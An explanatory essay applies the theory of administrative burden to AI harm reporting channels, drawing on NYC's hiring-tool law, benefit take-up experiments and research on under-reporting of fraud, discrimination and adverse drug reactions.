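# Administrative Burden in AI Incident Reporting and Complaint Channels

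## How reports of AI harm reach overseers, and what reporting costs

Researchers in public administration use the term "administrative burden" for the difficulties a person faces when dealing with an institution. They developed the idea largely to explain why people go without benefits they are legally entitled to. It also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because some AI harm comes to light only when somebody takes the trouble to report it. An overseer is anyone with the power or duty to act on such harm: a regulator, a database editor, a company's safety team, a court or a legislature. A reporting channel is any way for a person or firm to tell an overseer about a harm, a hazard or a breach of the rules.

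Consider a New York City resident who applies for a job at an office in the city, receives a rejection and suspects that software made the decision. Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers to use an automated employment decision tool on her application unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has given notice of its use. The instructions for complaining are in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the agency that enforces the law. Before that agency hears from her, she has to:

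1. know that the law exists and who enforces it;
2. find out whether the employer used such a tool at all;
3. judge whether the law covers the tool, which depends on how much weight the employer gave to its output;
4. decide whether her grievance is a missing audit or notice, which this agency handles, or discrimination, which belongs to the city's Commission on Human Rights;
5. call the city's 311 line or go to the agency's website, and describe the job, the name and type of the tool, any notice she received and the violation she suspects.

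Finding out about the tool is hard even for people with training. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They confirmed published audits at 18 employers and notices at 13. The students often gave up, after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. Later emails to employers turned up two audits that the searches had missed. Some of the employers may not use such a tool, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants.

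The law still depends on complaints, because it gives the agency no power to look for violations and job seekers no right to sue. The researchers knew of no complaint when they published. According to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), the agency had still received none by September 2024, more than fourteen months after enforcement began.

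### Four kinds of channel

The applicant can complain to a regulator, a public body that enforces rules, receives allegations that someone has broken them, and can penalise offenders.

Incident databases collect and publish accounts of AI harm so that others can learn from them, but their editors have no power over the companies involved. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. Anyone may submit a report to either, and editors review it before publication, according to a comparison of the two in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

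Whistleblower routes serve employees and contractors who learn of a danger or a breach through their work. These routes may lead to a manager, a board, a regulator or a legislature.

Company report forms let users tell the firm that runs a product what went wrong. The firm is often best placed to fix the fault, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse reports that stay in the firm's internal files.

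A country may have no reporting channel built for AI. South Korea's general AI statute creates none, so the available route is the financial regulator's older incident system, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). India handles some AI incidents through its cyber-incident system. These systems mostly serve companies, and someone searching a government website for "AI" could easily miss them.

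People use these channels to submit incident reports, complaints and whistleblower disclosures. An incident report describes an event so that others can understand it and prevent a repeat; it need not accuse anyone. A complaint alleges that somebody broke a rule or wronged the complainant, and asks for a remedy or a penalty. A whistleblower's disclosure passes on inside information, sometimes before any harm has occurred. The same fault can lead to all three. Columbia News Service describes a hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". A rejected applicant could complain to a regulator, a researcher could file an incident report with the AIID, and an engineer at the vendor could disclose the tool's test results.

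Mandatory reporting typically applies to businesses, while users and the public may report voluntarily, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes. Overseers also disagree about what counts as an incident. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts events that nearly caused harm, whereas the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. A person who wants to report a near miss therefore has to find out who would accept it.

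### The three costs, and how burden differs from red tape and sludge

*Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) starts from an earlier definition of burden as a person's experience of policy implementation as onerous, and divides that experience into three costs.

Learning costs come from searching for information about a service and working out whether it applies. The job applicant faces them when she tries to find out whether a tool screened her, whether the law covers it and which agency to approach. Having two agencies adds to these costs. Moynihan uses the term administrative fragmentation for cases where one task requires dealing with several bodies, each with its own rules and document requirements. New York reduces the problem a little because its consumer agency forwards discrimination claims to the Commission.

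Compliance costs come from completing forms, supplying documents and answering further questions. The request for the tool's name and type is hard to meet because the employer may never have told the applicant either one.

Psychological costs include stigma, stress and loss of control over one's own affairs. A job applicant may worry that an employer she still hopes to work for will hear of her complaint, and an engineer who reports her own company may fear for her job. These examples extend the theory to AI. Moynihan and colleagues drew theirs from programmes such as food stamps, where some eligible people would not apply because they did not want others to see them using the benefit.

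How burdensome a requirement is depends on how it looks to the person facing it. Moynihan and colleagues warn that requirements that seem minor to the administrator who designs them can have dramatic effects on the people who face them. The New York guide tells complainants that they "should include all of the following", and lists the name of the tool. The agency might well accept a complaint without the name, but an applicant who cannot supply it has good reason to assume the agency won't, and to give up.

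People often call all of this red tape, but researchers use the term more narrowly. Most empirical studies follow a 1993 definition by the public administration scholar Barry Bozeman, which GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration* (2022) quotes: rules that remain in force and take effort to comply with but do not serve their purpose. Red tape is a fault in the rules, whereas burden, as Moynihan explained in an interview with the journalist Kalena Thomhave, is about how people experience them. A sensible rule can therefore be burdensome. For example, an investigator has an obvious use for the name of a hiring tool, so asking for it is hardly red tape in Bozeman's sense, even if the answer is hard to find.

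The term "sludge" adds a judgement about proportion. *Sludge Audits* (Sunstein, 2020) defines it as "excessive or unjustified frictions" and applies it to private firms as well as public bodies. *Measuring Administrative Friction* (Atzori, 2025) treats an identity check that prevents fraud as justified if the burden is proportionate to the risk, but classes as sludge a requirement to hand in documents in person when they could be sent electronically. By the same test, asking a complainant for an email address is justified if an investigator needs it to follow up. Turning her away because she cannot name the AI tool would be sludge if the agency could get the name from the employer.

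*Burdens, Sludge, Ordeals, Red Tape, Oh My!* (Madsen, Mikkelsen and Moynihan, 2020) compares these ideas with the older idea of an ordeal, a hurdle that an institution imposes in the hope that only people with real need or a strong case will go through it. Whether a hard form screens people this way is an empirical question that matters to any overseer worried about receiving too many weak reports.

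### Claiming a benefit and filing a report

Take-up is the share of people entitled to something who get it. *Take up* (Bearson and Sunstein, 2023) reports that in nearly a quarter of high-income countries, the take-up of social benefits is 40% or less. Take-up also varies widely between programs within a country. In the United States, almost everyone eligible for Social Security pensions receives them, while Moynihan and colleagues give an estimate of about two-thirds for food stamps. They attribute the difference to the work of telling eligible people from ineligible ones, which requires every applicant to fill in forms and provide proof. Experiments that change these requirements are the strongest evidence that effort affects take-up.

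The equivalent for harm is the reporting rate, the share of harms of a given kind, or in a given group, that people report to a given channel. Benefit offices and complaints offices both wait for people to come forward, and both need a way to sort valid cases from invalid ones. In both, people have to make the effort before they see any result, and they may get none.

A simple model of benefit claims shows how far the comparison goes. Bearson and Sunstein describe a formula that the economist Robert Moffitt published in 1983, in which a person's well-being is

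$$U = U(Y + \gamma P B) - \phi P$$

$Y$ is income without the programme, $B$ is the benefit, and $P$ is 1 if a person claims and 0 otherwise. $\phi$ is the fixed loss of utility from claiming, and $\gamma$ adjusts the value of the benefit for any stigma that grows with its size. A person claims when $U(Y + \gamma B) - U(Y)$ is greater than $\phi$. Moffitt was modelling stigma, but $\phi$ could also include time spent searching and filling in forms.

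For many people who report AI harm, $B$ is close to zero. A successful complaint in New York could lead to a civil penalty for the employer but would not get the applicant the job. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* lists the incentive for reporting to both the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository as "None". If $B$ is zero, any cost is enough to stop a purely self-interested person from reporting.

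People do report, though. The two databases held 657 and 905 incidents in May 2024, so the formula must leave out some motive, perhaps concern for the next person, anger or a wish for recognition. Sidhu and colleagues mention that the AIID publishes a leaderboard of its submitters. The biggest weakness in the analogy with benefit claimants is that a report mostly helps strangers. The same amount of effort could therefore deter reporters more than claimants, but a person with a strong sense of duty might also put up with more than any claimant would. Figures from benefit programmes cannot show which effect is larger.

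The analogy is also weaker for private channels. Moynihan and colleagues wrote about citizens dealing with the state, which in principle wants eligible people to receive their benefits. A company that collects reports about its own product may not entirely want them. Sunstein's concept of sludge has covered firms from the start, and Moynihan's *About Time* describes how the Biden administration extended its campaign against burdens from public services to private companies. This is evidence that people meet similar hassles in both settings, but it does not show that they respond in the same way. The three costs are still a useful checklist of reasons someone might give up on a company's form.

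### Why missing reports leave no trace

A benefit agency can estimate how many eligible people it misses, because rules define who qualifies and surveys show roughly how many such people there are. Nobody has comparable data on people wronged by AI systems, and a job applicant may not know that she is one of them. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who wrote a book on hiring software, told Columbia News Service that job seekers get a rejection, or hear nothing, and do not know why.

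The count of reports is a poor substitute. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that it mixes together three quantities: how readily people report, how widely a system is in use, and how often it does harm per use. The second of these is exposure, meaning how many people, uses or decisions could have produced the harm. Put as a product:

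reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

In a hypothetical case, a tool screens 100,000 applicants and wrongly rejects 1,000 of them. If one in a thousand of those rejected complains, the regulator receives one complaint. It would also receive one complaint if the tool wrongly rejected only one applicant and she complained, although the tool would have done a thousandth of the harm.

New York's lack of complaints has several possible explanations. AI tools may have screened fewer applicants, since Columbia News Service found employers who gave up the tools to avoid the audits. The tools may also have been fair. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group, and only nine of the 386 measurements in the published audits fell below that threshold. But employers choose what to publish. Auditors interviewed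 for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private, and that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths test. Finally, applicants may have had grounds to complain but been unable to tell. The students' failed searches make that hard to dismiss, though they don't show how many valid complaints were never made.

The absence of a complaint is ambiguous, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from the same problem on the employers' side. When an employer has published no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law, uses no tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the rules.

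Companies' automatic monitoring detects only some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were operational faults in services that engineers were already monitoring. When a harm affects many people slightly, Sidhu and colleagues think detection may depend entirely on reports from those affected.

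The people who run a reporting channel are badly placed to notice the burden it imposes. Atzori observes that administrators who design a procedure rarely go through it as citizens do. If an agency makes its form longer and complaints fall, the fall looks the same as one caused by better behaviour from employers. Mengesha and colleagues therefore treat the harm recorded in public databases as a minimum. They found 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database about chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 separate harms.

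## What benefit programmes show about effort and participation

Economists have tested whether more people claim benefits when an agency changes its form or offers help with it, in experiments on tens of thousands of people at a time. Herd and Moynihan (2025) review the field in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. They conclude that administrative burdens can substantially limit access to services that people want and have a legal right to, and that those with the greatest needs "may struggle more" to overcome them. They are right to say "may", because the experiments have produced conflicting results about who drops out.

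Healthcare Economist's *Why don't more people take up public services* (2025) lists the review's take-up figures for US programmes: 82% for food stamps (well above the older estimate of two-thirds), 77% for the earned income tax credit, 50% for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) among adults, and 28% for the main cash welfare programme. These programmes differ in paperwork, but also in what they pay and how people regard them, so the gaps alone cannot show how effort affects take-up.

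### Clearer notices and shorter forms

The earned income tax credit is a payment that low-paid US workers claim through their tax return. For *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, to write to 35,050 people in California. All appeared to qualify for the 2009 credit but had not claimed it or responded to an earlier reminder. To claim it, they only had to sign a one-page worksheet and post it back in a stamped envelope. A typical recipient of the letter earned about $14,000 and stood to gain over $500.

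The researchers randomly varied the mailing. Of the people who received a dense two-page notice and a longer worksheet, 14% claimed the credit. A one-page notice with a prominent headline and a shorter worksheet raised that to 23%, and stating the maximum possible credit in the headline raised it to 31%. The longer worksheet alone reduced claims by four percentage points, although its extra questions concerned conditions that, according to the tax records, every recipient already met.

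Adding an estimate of how long the worksheet would take did not help, nor did promising that nobody would be penalised for an honest mistake. Adding a flyer that explained the credit lowered the response rate by four percentage points.

Bhargava and Manoli showed versions of the mailing to 2,800 people online to find out why. Readers of the dense notice understood less of it, and readers of the longer worksheet thought it less likely that they qualified. Neither group was willing to pay more for help with the form, so the extra material probably did not look like much extra work. It seems to have made people less attentive, or made them doubt that they qualified.

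Complexity also reduced responses more among poorer people. Among filers with dependants, the simpler notice raised the response rate by 8.4 percentage points for those below the median income and by 3.6 points for those above it. People who never responded were due $788 on average, compared with $511 for those who did. The share of claims denied stayed at around 1%, but the IRS had already screened the mailing list for eligibility, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a simpler form attracts invalid claims.

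### Help with applying, and messages that changed nothing

*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) separated the effect of knowing about a benefit from the effect of having help to claim it. The study covered about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who were on Medicaid, and therefore probably qualified for food stamps, but did not receive them. A third heard nothing. Another third received a letter and a reminder postcard from the state, with a number to call to apply. The rest received an almost identical letter with the number of a non-profit organisation, whose staff filled in the application with the caller, helped to collect documents and dealt with the state's follow-up questions.

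After nine months, 6% of the first group had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received only information and 18% of those who were also offered help. About 30% of people phoned in response to each letter, so the difference between the latter two groups is probably due to the help itself rather than the prospect of it. Offering help also cost more, at roughly $60 for each additional person enrolled, compared with $20 for information alone.

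Information had no measurable effect in a much larger set of trials. *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* (Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues, 2022) reports six randomised experiments in California that tested messages about state and federal tax credits, with a million observations. The experiments focused on households that might not be filing tax returns. For a single parent with two children and earnings of around $7,000, the credits could be worth up to $5,500. The researchers tried letters and texts, formal and informal designs, government and charity senders, and average and personalised credit amounts. Some messages gave the address of a free tax-help site. None had a meaningful effect on whether households filed a return or claimed a credit, and the trials were large enough to rule out an effect as big as the average in earlier research on "nudges". People had noticed the messages,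 since a fair number visited the linked websites.

Linos and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier results largely to the difficulty of the task. Bhargava and Manoli wrote to people who had already filed a return and only had to send back a worksheet. Many of the Californians would have had to file a whole return, perhaps for the first time. Directions to a tax-help site also leave the recipient with far more to do than a phone call in which someone else completes the form.

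People who miss out on a benefit often blame a lack of information. In a French survey that Bearson and Sunstein cite, 68% of people eligible for a minimum-income benefit gave this as a reason for not claiming. The California trials suggest that information may not be enough when people still have a hard task to complete.

### The ordeal argument

If effort keeps eligible people away, the obvious response is to remove it. Economists have a long-standing reason for hesitating, which the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser set out in 1982. It goes roughly like this:

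1. An agency wants to help people in need but cannot easily observe who they are.
2. Applying takes effort, and that effort costs people with less need more. A morning in a queue, for example, costs a high earner more in lost wages.
3. People weigh the cost against what they would gain, and judge both correctly.
4. People with little need therefore stay away, while those in real need still apply.
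5. The gain from directing help to the right people is worth more than the time that applicants waste.

Effort screens well, then, only if the people with the most at stake find it worth paying. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's model shows what has to hold. In simplified form, a person of type $j$ applies when

$$(1+\varepsilon_j)B > \Lambda\kappa_j + c$$

$B$ is the value of the benefit, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the person's error in judging it, which is negative if she underrates it. $\Lambda$ is the size of the hurdle, which the agency controls, $\kappa_j$ is how heavily the hurdle falls on people of that type, and $c$ is a burden specific to the individual. The classic argument assumes $\varepsilon_j$ is zero and $\kappa_j$ is larger for people with less need. If needy people underrate the benefit or find the form harder than others, a higher hurdle can turn away the people who need the benefit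 most.

Some field evidence supports the argument. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) describes an experiment in Indonesia in which Alatas and colleagues compared automatic enrolment in a welfare programme with a requirement to apply in person. The requirement disproportionately screened out households with higher incomes.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's results are consistent with this, though they reduced effort rather than adding it. Making it easier to apply brought in people who needed the help less. The people who enrolled because of their letters qualified for smaller payments than those who enrolled unprompted, had fewer hospital visits and chronic illnesses, and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language.

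### When need and capacity move in opposite directions

The main reply to the ordeal argument is that the circumstances that make people need state help also make forms harder for them to complete. Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues (2019), in *Human Capital and Administrative Burden*, apply this to scarcity, ill health and cognitive decline in old age. In their account, all three impair executive function, the mental abilities people use to plan, stay on task and catch their own mistakes.

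A person with less of this capacity may never work out which programme fits her, or may keep putting off the application. Once she starts, she is more likely to miss deadlines, make errors and get upset when the process goes wrong. Officials may take the missed deadlines for laziness and become less willing to relax a rule for her. Christensen and colleagues offer much of this as a prediction based on studies of classroom learning and clinical psychology, and they acknowledge that learning mathematics differs from learning about benefits.

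Bearson and Sunstein describe how scarcity has a similar effect on people who are otherwise well. Someone short of money focuses disproportionately on the immediate problem, such as this week's rent, and overlooks later gains. Most people also give extra weight to the present, and applying requires all the effort now in return for something later.

In the ordeal model, all this corresponds to a change in which group finds it harder to apply. Deshpande and Li show in an appendix that the model behind Nichols and Zeckhauser's result can produce the opposite one if applying takes mental effort instead of time. An hour in a queue is a small burden for someone with no job to go to, while an hour of dense paperwork can be a very large one for someone who is ill or reads poorly.

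Deshpande and Li's study of US Social Security office closures provides the strongest evidence that friction can drive away the people a programme is for. The offices help people file disability claims, but other agencies make the medical decisions. The government closed 118 offices from 2000 onwards. Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later, because the timing of closures appeared to be random even though the choice of offices was not.

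Applications fell by 10% in the areas that lost an office, and the number of people who went on to receive benefits fell by 16%. The effect lasted for at least two years and was largest for people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings. Yet the extra effort seems small, at about ten minutes more driving to the next office and about five minutes more waiting there. Driving distance explained only 4% of the fall in applications. More than half came from congestion at the neighbouring offices, which affected people who phoned as well as those who visited.

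### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as good targeting. Deshpande and Li ask whether an application becomes more or less likely to succeed after the cost of applying rises. If $\Delta_A$ is the proportional change in applications and $\Delta_R$ the proportional change in successful ones, targeting improves only when

$$\frac{1+\Delta_R}{1+\Delta_A} > 1$$

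For the office closures, the ratio is 0.84/0.90, or about 0.93, so targeting got worse. In Pennsylvania, about 75% of applications succeeded in all three groups, so the ratio is close to 1. By this measure, the letters and phone help did not worsen targeting. They look worse only when targeting is measured by how poor or ill the new recipients were.

The estimated effect also depends on who counts as deserving. Under the government's definition of disability, Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times what they saved. If only the most severely disabled people count as deserving, they estimate a net gain.

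The studies also observed different people. A small cut in effort attracts people who were already close to applying, and they may differ from those who were far from it. The 70% of people in Pennsylvania who never phoned looked poorer and sicker than those who did. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo suggest that other kinds of outreach, such as efforts to reach people who do not open their post, might have quite different results. So although help drew in less needy people in their study, friction may also have kept out the neediest, through obstacles that a letter and a phone number could not remove.

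Timing may matter as well. According to a Becker Friedman Institute research brief, a burden may fall at the first application or at recertification, the later check that a recipient still qualifies, and its effects may differ between populations. The evidence cannot support a general rule that friction screens people well or badly, because the result depends on the hurdle and on who has to clear it.

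### Would effort screen out weak reports of harm?

Deshpande and Li's test applies to any reporting channel whose staff sort sound reports from unsound ones. A new hurdle raises the share of sound reports if their number falls by a smaller percentage than the total number of reports.

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 complaints a year, 300 of them sound, and then requires complainants to name the AI tool. Complaints drop to 700. If 240 of those are sound, the share of sound complaints has risen from 30% to 34%. If only 180 are, it has fallen to 26%. Even in the better case, the regulator loses 60 sound complaints, and the ratio does not show how serious they were, because a complaint about a lost livelihood counts the same as one about a missing notice. An overseer would need to track severity separately, as Deshpande and Li did for disability.

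Under the model, friction should work best when reporters have to provide something that a real incident supplies anyway. A person who received dangerous advice from a chatbot will often still have the conversation on her phone and can send a copy in a minute, while somebody passing on a rumour has nothing to send. Friction is also safer when reporters understand how serious the harm was and stand to gain in proportion to it, for instance through a refund or a reversed decision.

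By this logic, requiring job applicants to name the hiring tool is a poor way to screen complaints, since an applicant with a strong case is no more likely to know the name than one with a weak case. For other people, the harm reduces their ability to report it. Someone whom a chatbot has encouraged to self-harm may be unable to complete a long form, as may a sick person who has wrongly lost a benefit because of an automated decision. In such cases, a reporting channel that demands a lot of effort could lose the most serious reports first.

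A deeper problem with using ordeals for reports is that a reporter's effort is a poor guide to the report's value. A benefit claimant's willingness to make an effort is at least some guide to her need, but a report mostly helps people other than the reporter. An engineer who notices a near miss may have very useful information for a regulator but gain nothing by reporting it, while someone with a grudge may complete even a burdensome form.

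In Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's model, if everyone judges their own interest correctly, more people apply for benefits than is best for society, because recipients may work less and so pay less tax. By contrast, a sound report takes up some staff time but may protect people who never hear of it, so self-interested people would send too few sound reports even without a hurdle. The case for deliberate ordeals is therefore weaker for harm reports than for benefits, though a channel that receives more reports than its staff can read still needs some way to sort them.

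Programmes can ask for less without getting worse information. Fannin (2025), in *Can reducing administrative burdens increase benefit amounts?*, studied a policy that cut what food-stamp recipients had to report between eligibility checks. Payment errors fell and benefits rose. A complaint form with fewer questions might likewise collect fewer wrong answers, but this would need testing.

### Which findings carry over to reporting

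All these studies concern people seeking money or services for themselves, so anything they suggest about reporting AI harm is an inference. The safest inference is that doubt about qualifying, which seems to matter to people claiming benefits, could matter as much to a complainant who is unsure whether her case counts. Bhargava and Manoli found that the size of the advertised credit did not drive the response. Among people with dependants, an advertised figure of $3,043 brought in more claims than one of $5,657, perhaps because people assumed they would already have heard about so large a sum if they were entitled to it. Questions that the overseer could answer from its own records are obvious ones to cut.

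Personal help probably carries over too, since it removes work whatever the form is for. It would still tend to reach people willing to pick up the phone. Putting a form online is a less reliable improvement. Healthcare Economist quotes the 2025 review on Indiana, which hired IBM to automate its benefits system. People could apply remotely, but the system was inflexible and full of errors, and enrolment in food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid fell, especially in poorer counties.

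The null results give reason to doubt that notices will generate complaints. Linos and colleagues cite a study in which requiring employers to tell staff about the tax credit had no effect on claims. The notices required by New York's hiring law could fail in the same way, because an applicant who reads one still has to do most of the work of complaining. A notice is more likely to generate complaints if it leads directly to a short form.

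The findings on stigma do not apply to AI incident reporting, where an employee may fear retaliation. Bhargava and Manoli's attempts to reduce stigma had no positive effect, but few of the people they surveyed thought badly of those who claim the credit, and nobody risks a job by claiming it.

The effect sizes don't transfer to AI reporting either. The IRS had a list of people who probably qualified for the credit and could tell them what they might receive. Overseers of AI can seldom identify likely claimants or tell them what to expect. People harmed by AI may also have less chance to learn from experience. Of the people who received Bhargava and Manoli's mailings, 24.5% claimed the credit for the following tax year, against 15.8% for the year before the experiment, so some may have remembered what they had learned. The tax credit is available every year, but someone harmed by an AI system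 may need a reporting channel only once.

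## Who complains about harm and who stays silent

There is no independent count of AI harm, so the share that gets reported is unknown. Researchers have made such counts for consumer fraud, discrimination and bad reactions to medicines by surveying the public, obtaining fraudulent companies' customer lists, or monitoring patients closely. In each field, most of the harm never reached an official body.

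### Consumer fraud

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sponsored fraud surveys in 2005, 2011 and 2017. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) uses them to examine whether victims complained, and to whom. About 45% complained to someone beyond their family and friends. Most of these complained to the seller or manufacturer (30% of all victims) or to a bank, card company or other payment service (12%). Only 4.8% of victims complained to a government agency or to a Better Business Bureau, a non-profit organisation that takes complaints about companies. If people harmed by AI behave the same way, companies will hear of far more cases than regulators do.

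Complaint rates varied widely with the kind of fraud. Of people billed for something they never agreed to buy, 61% complained to somebody, while fewer than 20% of people who bought fraudulent credit card insurance or computer repairs did. Around 20% of victims of debt-relief fraud complained to an agency or a bureau, compared with less than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product.

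Surveys rely on people accurately remembering and describing what happened to them. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) avoided this problem by using nine law-enforcement cases in which the FTC had the company's customer records. It compared the customers in those records, who were the victims, with the people who had complained about the same companies to the FTC, Better Business Bureaus and other bodies that share their complaints in one database.

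Complaints ranged from 0.35 to 144 per 1,000 victims. In the five cases where victims lost about $30 to $110 on average, there were at most eight complaints per 1,000. In the four where they lost about $500 or more, there were at least 28.

Raval then matched victims and complainants to census data for their zip codes. After allowing for income, education and other factors, the ratio of complaints to victims was 61% lower in an entirely Black area than in one with no Black residents, and 43% lower in an entirely Hispanic area than in one with no Hispanic residents. These estimates compare neighbourhoods, so they may not hold for individuals.

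Anderson, by contrast, found no statistically significant difference between racial and ethnic groups overall. The two results may be compatible, because Anderson counted complaints to anyone, including the seller, while Raval mostly counted complaints that reached an outside body. Victims in different groups might be equally likely to ask the seller for their money back but differ in how likely they are to complain to an outside body.

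Raval tested several explanations for the gap:

- **Lack of information.** People who have lost thousands of dollars know that something went wrong and have good reason to find out where to complain. In those cases the gap should shrink, but for Black areas it was larger (80%, against 52% where losses were small). For Hispanic areas it was smaller but still large (47%, against 76%).
- **Distrust of government.** The gap also appeared in complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, which are not part of the government. In national surveys, Black and Hispanic Americans were at least as likely as white Americans to say that they trusted government officials.
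- **Language.** The Hispanic gap disappeared in areas where half the residents spoke a language other than English, although this estimate is imprecise.

Raval favors alienation as the explanation, meaning that people feel excluded from mainstream institutions or doubt that complaining will help their community. The evidence is indirect. In the same surveys, 39% of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents. The study establishes that a gap exists and weakens some explanations for it, but it cannot show how many more people would complain if complaining were easier.

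### Discrimination

*Being Muslim in the EU* (2024), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on a survey of 9,604 Muslim immigrants and descendants of immigrants in 13 countries. Of those who felt they had suffered discrimination in the year before the survey, 6% had reported an incident to anyone. Most of them went to an employer, the police or the place where it happened. Only 4% of those who reported went to an equality body, a national agency that helps victims of discrimination. That is about one in 400 of everyone who felt discriminated against.

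"Harm" here means what respondents felt had happened, and nobody verified their accounts. The reporting rate was 21% in Sweden and 2% in Italy. It was 3% among people who had lived in the country for less than nine years and 9% among those who had lived there for 10 to 19.

Lack of knowledge only partly explains this. Almost two-thirds of respondents had not heard of any equality body in their country. People with a university-level education were twice as likely to know of one as people with little schooling (49% against 24%), but FRA found no notable difference in how often the two groups reported. According to Eunews, 60% of respondents in an FRA survey of LGBTIQ people knew of an equality body, but only 11% of victims had reported discrimination to an official body.

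FRA (2025) announced that Roma and Travellers were becoming more aware of equality bodies, but that fewer than 6% reported discrimination, down from 16% in 2016. FRA's *Rights of Roma and Travellers in 13 European countries* (2025) adds that their trust in the police and the legal system had risen. The two surveys covered partly different countries, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Even so, the fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that people will report once they know where to go. The Californian trials in which messages about tax credits had no effect on claims also count against this idea.

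### Reactions to medicines

Drug regulators rely on doctors, pharmacists and patients to tell them about side effects that clinical trials missed. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported.

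Serious adverse drug reactions were only sometimes more likely to be reported. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median rate for serious reactions was still 95%.

For a long time, many countries accepted reports of adverse drug reactions only from health professionals. EU legislation of 2012 let patients report directly, but *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) puts their share of all reports at only 9% in 2014. Patients' reports contained fewer clinical facts than professionals' reports, but described symptoms in more detail and explained how a reaction affected daily life. *Severity and Management of Adverse Drug Reactions* credits patient reporting with raising reporting rates, and cites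 a study in which patients identified possible new reactions that professionals had not reported.

A regulator that hears about AI mainly from companies might similarly gain from hearing directly from users, though it might hear mostly from the better educated. Three of the 13 studies that Costa and colleagues reviewed found a link between education and reporting, and in all three the more educated patients were more likely to report. None of this research shows what a simpler form would achieve, because the reform changed who was allowed to report, not how hard reporting was.

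### The reasons people give

Researchers have also asked people why they stayed silent. The table sorts the answers of three groups by type of burden: the Muslim respondents who had reported nothing to anyone, patients in the studies that Costa and colleagues reviewed, and 305 pharmacists surveyed for *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. The questions differed and people could usually give several reasons, so the percentages cannot be compared across columns.

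| Reason | Muslims in the EU | Patients (range across studies) | Pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning costs | Did not know how or where to complain (under 19%) | Did not recognise a reaction, or did not know about reporting (11–73%) | Unsure which reactions to report (44%); unsure that the drug was the cause (32.5%) |
| Compliance costs | Had no proof (22%) | Too much time or work (4–17%) | Lack of time (28.5%); complicated form (18%) |
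| Psychological costs | Did not want to create trouble (19%) | Unsupportive doctor (no overall figure) | Fear of legal consequences (15%) |
| Belief that nothing will happen | Nothing would change (39%) | No feedback or action on earlier reports (no overall figure) | Reporting does not seem worthwhile (16%) |
| Harm seems minor or familiar | Too trivial (31%); happens all the time (22%) | Serious reactions are already well documented (15–36%) | Reaction not severe (54%); reaction widely known (26%) |

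Some answers could go in more than one row. "I had no proof" describes a compliance cost if the channel demands evidence. If the channel would have accepted the person's account without proof, it describes a learning cost, because she wrongly thought her case did not count. Someone who says that discrimination "happens all the time" may think it is normal, or may have given up on anyone stopping it.

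The last row does not fit the theory of burden well. A pharmacist who doesn't report a mild, well-known side effect may be making a sensible decision about what the regulator needs. The same decision does damage when everyone makes it about a harm that is small for each person but affects a great many people.

The reasons people give for not complaining are also imperfect evidence of their motives. Telling an interviewer that a complaint would have been useless is easier than admitting fear or shame. People who never looked for the complaint form cannot say whether it would have discouraged them.

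### Is "nothing will happen" a burden?

The belief that a report will achieve nothing differs from the other costs because it concerns what comes after the report. In a model like the earlier ones for benefit claims, a person reports when

$$pV > c$$

Here $p$ is her estimate of the chance that the report leads to action, $V$ is how much she would value that action, and $c$ is her total learning, compliance and psychological costs. $V$ can include benefits to strangers. Patients who report drug reactions often do so to spare others the same experience, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*.

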